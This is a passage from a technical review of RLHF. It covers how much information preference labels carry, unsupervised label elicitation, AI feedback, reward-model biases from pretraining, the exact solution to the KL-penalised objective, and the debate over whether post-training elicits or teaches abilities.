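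A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit. A set of 100,000 comparisons carries at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text. Noise lowers the figure. Suppose each label matches the majority's choice 84% of the time, the top of the range estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors. It then carries at most

1 + 0.84 × log₂ 0.84 + 0.16 × log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.37 bits

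about that choice, and the total falls to about 4.6 kilobytes. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, more than a million times as much. The answers in the comparisons contain far more information than the labels, but only the labels record which answer people preferred.

The 12.5 kilobytes of information in the labels are far too little to define truth or courtesy from nothing. One test question is whether San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston. Judging the answer takes facts about three cities, and the labels could hold such facts for only a tiny share of the questions people ask. The labels must therefore select among concepts the network already has, which takes much less information. In principle, 20 noiseless and well-chosen comparisons could single out one rule from about a million candidates, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

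The labels can still matter despite the bound, since a single bit can determine whether the reward model prefers the more honest answer or the less honest one. The labels can also combine several concepts with new weights, so the bound doesn't show that the network has one ready-made concept of a good answer. But the labels may be of little use to a network that lacks the concepts. In the WorldPM experiments, only the largest model got better at choosing correct answers on all six tests when given more votes.

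### Labels without annotators

If pretraining supplies the concepts, a base model should be able to label comparisons itself once it has a description of the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives a labelled dataset D the score

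U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities that the base model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

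The paper illustrates the score with four claims. Two compare lying with honesty, each calling a different one more harmless, and the other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule against contradictions leaves four ways to label these claims. Two of them mix the concepts, favouring either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. The base model assigns a higher probability to the labels favouring honesty and correct code because it has learned from ordinary text how people use the word "harmless".

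The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the base model assigns the highest probability given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start. The team then fine-tuned Llama base models on the finished labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on the labels supplied with each dataset.

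| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |

For the first two tasks, the supplied labels were the correct answers. For Alpaca, each label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. On Alpaca, ICM therefore did better than noisy individual judgements, which is easier than beating a careful panel.

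On a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as training on the true labels, so training on people's judgements would have limited the model's accuracy.

The team also tested whether wrong labels simply had little effect on the models. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did worse than those given ICM's, probably because ICM's labels fitted the model's own understanding of the task.

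### A reward model and an assistant

ICM can also replace the human labels in RLHF. The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported that a reward model built from Claude 3 Haiku scored 75.0% on RewardBench when trained on ICM labels and 72.2% when trained on human labels that Anthropic had collected for its products. An assistant trained against the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons with one trained against the human-label reward model.

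The revised paper used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the results were more mixed. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of responses to train one reward model on ICM labels and another on human labels, then trained an assistant against each. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

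Good human labels gave the strong model something that its own labels did not. With 5,000 labels, the human-supervised reward model was more accurate on average than the others. On two difficult tests, one of chat and one of mathematics, it reached 66%, while most of the others did little better than guessing.

People still chose the target, using a task description of about 60 characters: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". A sentence this short can replace thousands of comparisons only because the base model has already learned what the words mean.

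### What later tests found

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much of ICM's benefit can be achieved without an elaborate search. On Alpaca, showing the base model one example with a random label brought its accuracy within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The example seems to have shown the model what kind of judgement to make, even though its label carried no information. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on true labels.

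The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule used the correct labels to determine which answers had to match, so the 90.9% in the original paper may be too high.

All these results came from about 2,000 training examples. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on about 30,000, whose labels total less than 4 kilobytes. True labels then raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The team did not test ICM at this size. They think larger training runs probably teach the model something new, but the extra labels may also have selected more precisely among concepts it already had, and the experiment can't separate the two.

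A model's own labels can also reflect the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The team did not run ICM, but tested the simpler method of feeding predictions back as examples.

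### AI feedback

Developers had used a model's own judgement in training well before ICM. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons that train the reward model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it in *Constitutional AI* to make an assistant less harmful. They started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful, and had it criticise and rewrite its harmful answers according to about ten written principles. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers then produced pairs of new answers, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. These choices replaced all the human labels for harmlessness, but the labels for helpfulness still came from people.

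Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. This was partly because the target had changed. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, whereas the new principles discouraged evasion, and the researchers instructed crowdworkers in the final evaluation to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. A few sentences of principles changed behaviour that earlier assistants had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The researchers remark that principles containing so few bits of information deserve careful study.

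The experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough, because the assistant had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. A separate test in the paper comes closer to showing this. The team wrote 438 pairs of responses and had pretrained models pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one as a multiple-choice question. When the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, reasoned step by step first, they were nearly as accurate as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend with model size suggested that larger models would match it.

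### Reading preferences from inside the model

If a network already represents what makes an answer good, a very small trained component should be able to use that representation to score answers. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and used its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. A sparse autoencoder had already separated these activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They picked the 128 features that were active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then measured how far each answer's activations pointed in these 256 directions, and trained a small network of roughly 130,000 parameters to turn the measurements into a score.

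With Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, and about 1,000 training pairs for each task, this reached the following accuracy:

| Input to the small network | Safety | Resisting attempts to elicit harm | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All the activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The labels on 1,000 pairs contain at most 125 bytes of information, so the model must already have had nearly everything needed to tell these answers apart. Choosing particular features added only one to three points over the random directions, so the information was spread widely through the activations.

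However, the "it" in the model's name stands for instruction-tuned. Google had already post-trained the model, so some of the information may have come from earlier human feedback. *SparseRM* shows how little new data a reward model can need, but not that pretraining supplied the rest. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a similar reward model with features learned from general web text, including one for ethical considerations. But they also retrained the lower half of the language model on 80,000 comparisons, which makes it harder to tell what the model had already learned.

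*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which researchers can calculate from its outputs. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, which is not true of much text on the web. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that, in practice, a reward based on the model's own confidence favours trivial text because bland sentences are easy to predict.

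### Preferences left over from pretraining

A reward model also inherits preferences from its base model that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models.

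The team then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained with models built on Alibaba's Qwen. These tests used single-word answers, so they don't show how much the bias affects the choice between two full replies. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect with longer text, with reward models slightly favouring the outputs of their own base model, whichever preference data they trained on.

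So where the comparisons give little guidance, the reward model's judgement may reflect the base model's defaults instead of the annotators' views.

### What only people can supply

Some targets cannot be inferred from pretraining. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built an example in which a person always preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model surely had the concept of the sun, but nothing indicated that this person preferred poems that mentioned it.

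Local conventions work the same way. A newspaper may write "per cent" or "percent", and both appear many times in a base model's pretraining data. Only one bit of information is needed to specify which the editor wants, but it has to come from the editor or the house style guide.

Differences between groups are harder because neither side is mistaken. A flippant joke helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF, and a base model may be able to imitate both audiences without any indication of which one a given judgement reflects. Its confidence is a poor guide here. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, the methods they tested labelled both with about the same confidence.

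Expert labels also matter because a base model may have learned a common mistake as thoroughly as the correct answer, or may not know the answer at all. Making the model's labels consistent with one another cannot fix either problem.

The two explanations of RLHF's success are therefore compatible for the reward model. Pretraining lets a few thousand labels specify a target such as honesty or a particular audience's taste, and the human data determine which target that is. This also helps explain why comparisons can work better than a formula such as word overlap, because a comparison only has to indicate a distinction that the network can already make. For widely shared qualities, a written sentence may indicate it just as well.

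But a base model that can recognise a good answer may still be unable to write one in any practical number of attempts.

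## What it means to elicit an ability rather than teach it

Whether RLHF elicits abilities or teaches them depends on what the base model could already do within a practical number of attempts. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, which describes how perfect training would change the model's answers. This solution seems at first to suggest that RLHF elicits abilities.

### The exact solution

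For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the sum over all possible answers y of

π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The reward r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm. The objective then becomes −β times the sum of

π(y) × log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The products π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

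π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective equals β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model gives one of three answers:

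| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Uncommon | 0.099 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 3 | 403 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The rare answer becomes about 200 times more likely. A user who asks once now has a one-in-five chance of getting it instead of one in a thousand, which could easily look like a new ability. The policy doesn't always give this answer because doing so would earn a reward of 3 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log(1,000), or about 3.45, for a net score worse than with no training at all. With β at 0.4 the answer's share would be 46%, and with β at 0.25 it would be 96%, so a modest change in the penalty can change behaviour abruptly.

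An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, however high its reward. An answer with a reward of 3 and a probability of one in a trillion before training would also become 200 times more likely, but users would still almost never see it.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior belief about what to write, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the new policy is the revised belief. For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The new policy is then the starting model's distribution of texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

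This reading fits the elicitation theory, because Bayesian updating cannot make anything possible that the prior ruled out. Korbak and colleagues, however, were trying to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and earlier researchers had found that training on reward alone made models less fluent and more repetitive. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain some patterns in real RLHF, such as one found at Anthropic, where reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

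### Why the formula doesn't settle the matter

The rule that training teaches an ability only if its probability was zero beforehand almost never applies. A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token some chance. Every finite text that the generation rules allow therefore has a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* By that standard, even GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, could already write any proof, and no training could teach a language model anything.

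When RLHF follows supervised fine-tuning, the formula compares the policy with the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, and the fine-tuned model may already have learned something new.

Nor does a small KL divergence show that the policy has gained no abilities. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman analyses rewards that are either 1 or 0, as in RLVR. Raising the success rate on a prompt from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least

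q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A policy with a divergence of 10 could go from succeeding once in two billion attempts to succeeding half the time. Best-of-60,000 sampling has about the same divergence, but it would succeed on the same task only about once in 30,000 tries. So we can infer little from the divergence alone about which answers have become likely enough to find.

Real training also may not reach the exact solution. Dymetman gives two reasons. The network may be unable to represent that solution, and the optimiser may fail to find the best policy the network can represent. In his toy example, a model writes three tokens, and the output is correct if the first and last match. Nine sequences qualify, and the exact solution uses all nine. But in the trained policy each token could depend only on the one before it, and with β at 0.1 the policy wrote a single sequence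 97% of the time.

The factor by which training multiplies the starting probabilities also depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, judges each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's stable solution uses a factor other than exp(reward/β).

In RLVR, developers often make the penalty very weak or leave it out. *AGPO* (2026) compared three penalty settings on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that leaving the penalty out worked best. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.001 lowered first-attempt accuracy on the MATH test from 77.2% to 76.3%.

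Even without a penalty, the outcome of training depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model of RLVR that, without a penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar winner-take-all result and attributes it to the training dynamics, because the reward is the same for all correct answers.

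Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for winning, which a program can check. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the nine types of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit from the other obstacles, an effect that a per-prompt formula cannot describe.

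### Accessible support

A model's mathematical support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead use accessible support, the set of behaviours the model can produce in practice on a finite budget. Training that changes probabilities within this set is elicitation, while training that adds new behaviours to it is capability creation, their term for what corresponds to teaching.

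One view is that the type of training doesn't determine whether it teaches an ability or elicits one the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can introduce behaviour the weaker model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model may only amplify existing behaviour. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that training created an ability, and researchers also need to know where the successful answers came from.

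Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- **Basins:** the model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more stable. They place many kinds of instruction-following, formatting and style here.
- **Tails:** the behaviour is rare but turns up with repeated sampling. Training can make it common, which is easy to mistake for creation.
- **Barriers:** the behaviour depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Ordinary sampling seldom gets through them all, so the model needs help from search, tools or feedback on each step.
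- **Unsupported behaviour:** nothing the model generates comes close, and training has to bring in new information.

One objection is that reinforcement learning can discover strategies nobody demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can, but credit the search, tools or interaction that exposed those strategies rather than the reward. In ordinary RLVR, it is hard to separate the reward from the search, because each update changes which answers the policy tries next, making the training loop itself a kind of search.

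Their definition is also loose. They offer it as a diagnostic idea, with no single way to measure it. The budgets they mention include optimisation as well as sampling, and if the optimisation budget is large enough to cover the training run, everything the run achieves counts as already accessible.

Wu and colleagues give a version that researchers can test. Let s be a model's chance of answering a question correctly in one attempt. The question is accessible if s exceeds a chosen threshold. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts (pass@k, with k equal to n) is

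1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In the worked example, s is 0.001 for the rare answer, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 23% in 256 attempts and above 99.99% in 10,000. The same training run would probably count as teaching if judged by 256 attempts and as elicitation if judged by 10,000.

### Four hard cases

Suppose that training makes each of these successes reliable:

| Before training | Verdict with 100 attempts and a plain prompt | Verdict with more resources |
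|---|---|---|
| A model finds a proof once in a billion samples | Taught | Elicited, with billions of samples and a reliable checker |
| A pupil knows every step but never joins them | Taught | Elicited, if someone checks each step |
| A monkey hits typewriter keys at random | Taught | Taught, on any feasible budget |
| A model succeeds only with a better prompt | Taught | Elicited, if the budget covers finding the prompt |

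In the exact solution, producing the proof is a matter of ordinary reweighting. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof and β at 0.04, the ideal policy would give the proof about 99% of the time. But a real training run that sampled a million answers from the starting model would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves a related result about training on a fixed set of samples from the starting model: even a perfect optimiser cannot recover a good answer that is missing from the set.

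A 95% chance of finding the proof would take 3 billion samples, or 30 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens per sample. Someone or something would also have to recognise the proof. A checker that wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would accept about a thousand bad proofs for every real one. Wu and colleagues warn that rare false acceptances can distort results when the number of attempts is large.

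A pupil who picks the right next step 1% of the time has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving a ten-step problem, too low to succeed in any feasible number of attempts. If a teacher confirms each correct step before the pupil goes on, each step takes about 100 attempts and the whole solution about 1,000. The pupil's knowledge is the same in both cases, so how accessible an ability is depends on the kind of feedback as well as the number of attempts.

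Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a theoretical setting in which RLVR's success depends on how often the base model picks the right step. If the base model is poor, the right step may have no clear advantage over a wrong one, and training can reinforce faulty reasoning that sometimes reaches the correct answer. Joining the steps can also reasonably be considered a separate ability, in which case a model that could perform each step but not join them lacked that ability before training.

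A monkey typing at random on a 27-key keyboard has about one chance in 6 × 10²⁵ of producing "to be or not to be" in 18 keystrokes. Although that probability is above zero, nobody would say the monkey knows the line, and it doesn't know the line by the standard of accessible support either.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. If eventual success were enough to count as ability, a random guesser would be able to answer every such question. Repeated sampling is therefore evidence of ability only if the model does better than guessing, or if the answer is so long that guessing would almost never produce it.

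If a better prompt gets a model to do something, then in a reasonable sense the model already had the ability, because changing the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. In the InstructGPT experiments, a better prompt removed part of GPT-3's disadvantage relative to InstructGPT without any further training.

Whether training taught an ability or elicited it can depend on which prompts count in judging what the model could do before. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports training a strong model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using prompts that included wrong drafts from a weaker model. Afterwards the strong model solved more competition problems, even when it had many attempts at each. The paper describes this both as capability expansion and as the surfacing of dormant capabilities. Both descriptions can be right if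 "expansion" means going beyond what the model could do with a plain prompt, and "dormant" means that some other prompt could have drawn out the ability without the training.

If a prompt contains the solution, a model can copy it without already having the ability to solve the problem. Limits on prompts therefore have to cover how much information they supply as well as how many someone may try.

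### When the budget should decide

Dependence on the budget is useful for decisions about resources. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas an ability that requires teaching is harder to obtain. A company deciding whether to publish a model's parameters needs to know what someone could get out of the model with $10,000 and with $10 million, and it should expect the two answers to differ.

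Developers planning a training run face a similar decision. In the puzzle experiments, the model made a group of attempts at each problem, and it could learn to switch tools from a group only if at least one attempt switched and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the base model to estimate, before training, how many such groups a run would contain. With about 10, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. With about 35, it learned in half the runs, and with about 80, in nine out of ten.

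When the pretraining games showed the right switch in only one of 232 decisions, no run learned it on the original training budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget. The threshold of 35 is specific to these small models and this game, but the experiment shows that an ability that looks unreachable may only need a longer run.

The same dependence is a defect in an explanation of why RLHF works. The origin of a model's ability is a fact about its past, so it shouldn't change when computing becomes cheaper. Under Li and Liu's definition, that change could reclassify an ability from taught to elicited. Two researchers with identical data could also reach opposite conclusions by choosing different budgets. A claim of elicitation is therefore incomplete unless it states the number of attempts, the prompts and the method of checking answers.

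Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much a model absorbs from its training data. As the model works through n labelled examples, they record how many bits it needs to encode each correct label before training on it. They then subtract the bits the finished model would need for n new examples:

excess description length = (total bits during training) − n × (average bits per new example afterwards)

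Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first reaches that loss after 10 examples, so it has absorbed 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and absorbs about 450 bits. Both start and end with the same accuracy, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

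Experiments suggest that the low end of this scale is common. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap it measured for pretrained models.

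This measure still needs a cutoff between few bits and many, and the result depends on the training algorithm. It also assumes labelled examples, while the reinforcement learning step of RLHF provides only scores for answers the policy has written. The measure can also give a different result from a test based on a budget of attempts. If a model gives a particular proof once in a billion samples, encoding that proof with the model takes only about 30 bits. Someone who already has the proof can therefore train the model to give it with little supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning would first have to find it.

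## How little training turns a base model into an assistant

If a small amount of training can turn a base model into an assistant, the base model could probably already do most of what the assistant does. OpenAI relied on this argument when it described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Later researchers have measured the amount of training by the number of examples, changed words, parameters or bits. Most of their evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning or post-training as a whole, so it bears on RLHF only indirectly.

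### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the argument its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

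Researchers made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote another 200 answers in a consistent, helpful tone. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

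The 43% includes ties, so people still preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. The two assistants also had different base models, so we can't tell from this comparison what RLHF would have added to LIMA. A better-controlled comparison used the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples, and LIMA usually did better. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, but adding more examples of the same kind might not.

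LIMA also relied on human preferences. Its team took the highest-voted questions on Stack Exchange and the top answer to each, so thousands of forum users had already done much of the judging.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI published a more direct comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the GPT-4 base model, which averaged 73.7%, and to GPT-4 after RLHF, which averaged 74.0%. Some scores rose and others fell. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

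Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise the right answer among those supplied. OpenAI left out the written questions because the RLHF model's better grasp of instructions would probably have given it an advantage. Leaving them out makes the comparison a fairer test of knowledge, but it also excludes much of what people use an assistant for.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that, among newer models, the gap between base and post-trained models depends on the task. Base models score close to the best post-trained models built with similar computing power on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge. They score well below those models on hard mathematics problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. GPT-4's nearly unchanged average therefore seems typical of knowledge tests,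 but not of tasks in which the model has to work out or compose an answer.

### Most words stay the same

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

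The base model ranked the token the assistant model produced first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic words, such as "However" or "Thank", or parts of refusals and warnings. Tokens that carried facts were mostly ones both models ranked first.

This test makes prediction much easier for the base model, because it always continues the chat model's answer instead of its own. Once an answer begins "To find the total cost, multiply", the next few words are easy to predict. Small differences also add up. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. If the base model gave each of these a 5% chance, it would produce all 16 about once in 7 × 10²⁰ attempts. But that is the chance of one exact wording, and the base model may be able to give an equally good answer in many others.

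Lin and colleagues also tried to turn a base model into an assistant without further training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the chat version's 4.67. The 7-billion-parameter base model with URIAL scored slightly below its chat version. The team cautioned that coding, mathematics and tasks that require taking actions might still need training.

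The result held up less well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which a language model gives scores out of 10 to two successive answers in a conversation.

| Model | Base model with URIAL, first and second answer | Post-trained version, first and second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
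| Llama 3 70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

So post-training hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score, but the post-trained model held a much better conversation than the prompted base model.

Part of the gap came from the prompt, whose examples contained only one question and answer each. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score for second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more examples also helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, still below those of the post-trained models.

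The team also found that much of URIAL's success depended on how the model chose tokens. They tested Mistral 7B, another base model, by having it always take the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. It scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the unprompted base model did much worse, while the post-trained version did about equally well under every setting. In this case, training seems to have made good answers reliable across settings, which fits elicitation.

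### A small model steering a large one

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, found a way to give a large base model the effect of post-training without changing its parameters. They ran a small model before and after post-training alongside it, and used the difference between the two to adjust the large model's choice of each token:

new probability ∝ large base model's probability × (small tuned model's probability / small base model's probability)

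This has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with the ratio in place of exp(reward/β). If post-training makes the small model ten times as likely to begin with "To", the large model's odds of doing so also rise about tenfold.

The team used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter one:

| Model | Open-ended instructions, win rate | School mathematics, accuracy |
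|---|---|---|
| Small chat model alone | 82.5% | 23.0% |
| Large base model | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Large base model, steered | 88.0% | 32.0% |
| Large chat model | 90.4% | 51.8% |

Averaged over five measures, steering closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and the large chat model. The win rate on instructions is weak evidence about the large base model, because the small chat model did nearly as well alone. Mathematics is better evidence, because the steered model did better than either the small chat model or the large base model, so some of the ability must have come from the large model's pretraining. But steering closed only 53% of the gap on that measure.

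A related method, called Nudging, closed more of the gap. The forum post *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation* describes an experiment in which a small chat model supplied tokens only where a large base model was least certain. On the same kind of mathematics problem, the small model scored 25.5% by itself, the nudged 70-billion-parameter base model scored 46.2%, and the large chat model scored 48.5%. The inserted tokens tended to be transitional phrases. Because the small model got three-quarters of the problems wrong by itself, it is unlikely to have supplied the ability to solve them. This is strong evidence that the large base model already had most of the large chat model's ability at school mathematics.

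### Gains that continue with more training

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and URIAL had mostly tested conversation, where style matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law:

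accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b depends on the task and the model. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Such growth has to end before accuracy reaches 100%, but the team didn't see the early plateau that the hypothesis suggests.

They also sorted the errors of Llama 3 models by type and found that formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems. The type of example also mattered, as Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the test problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples.

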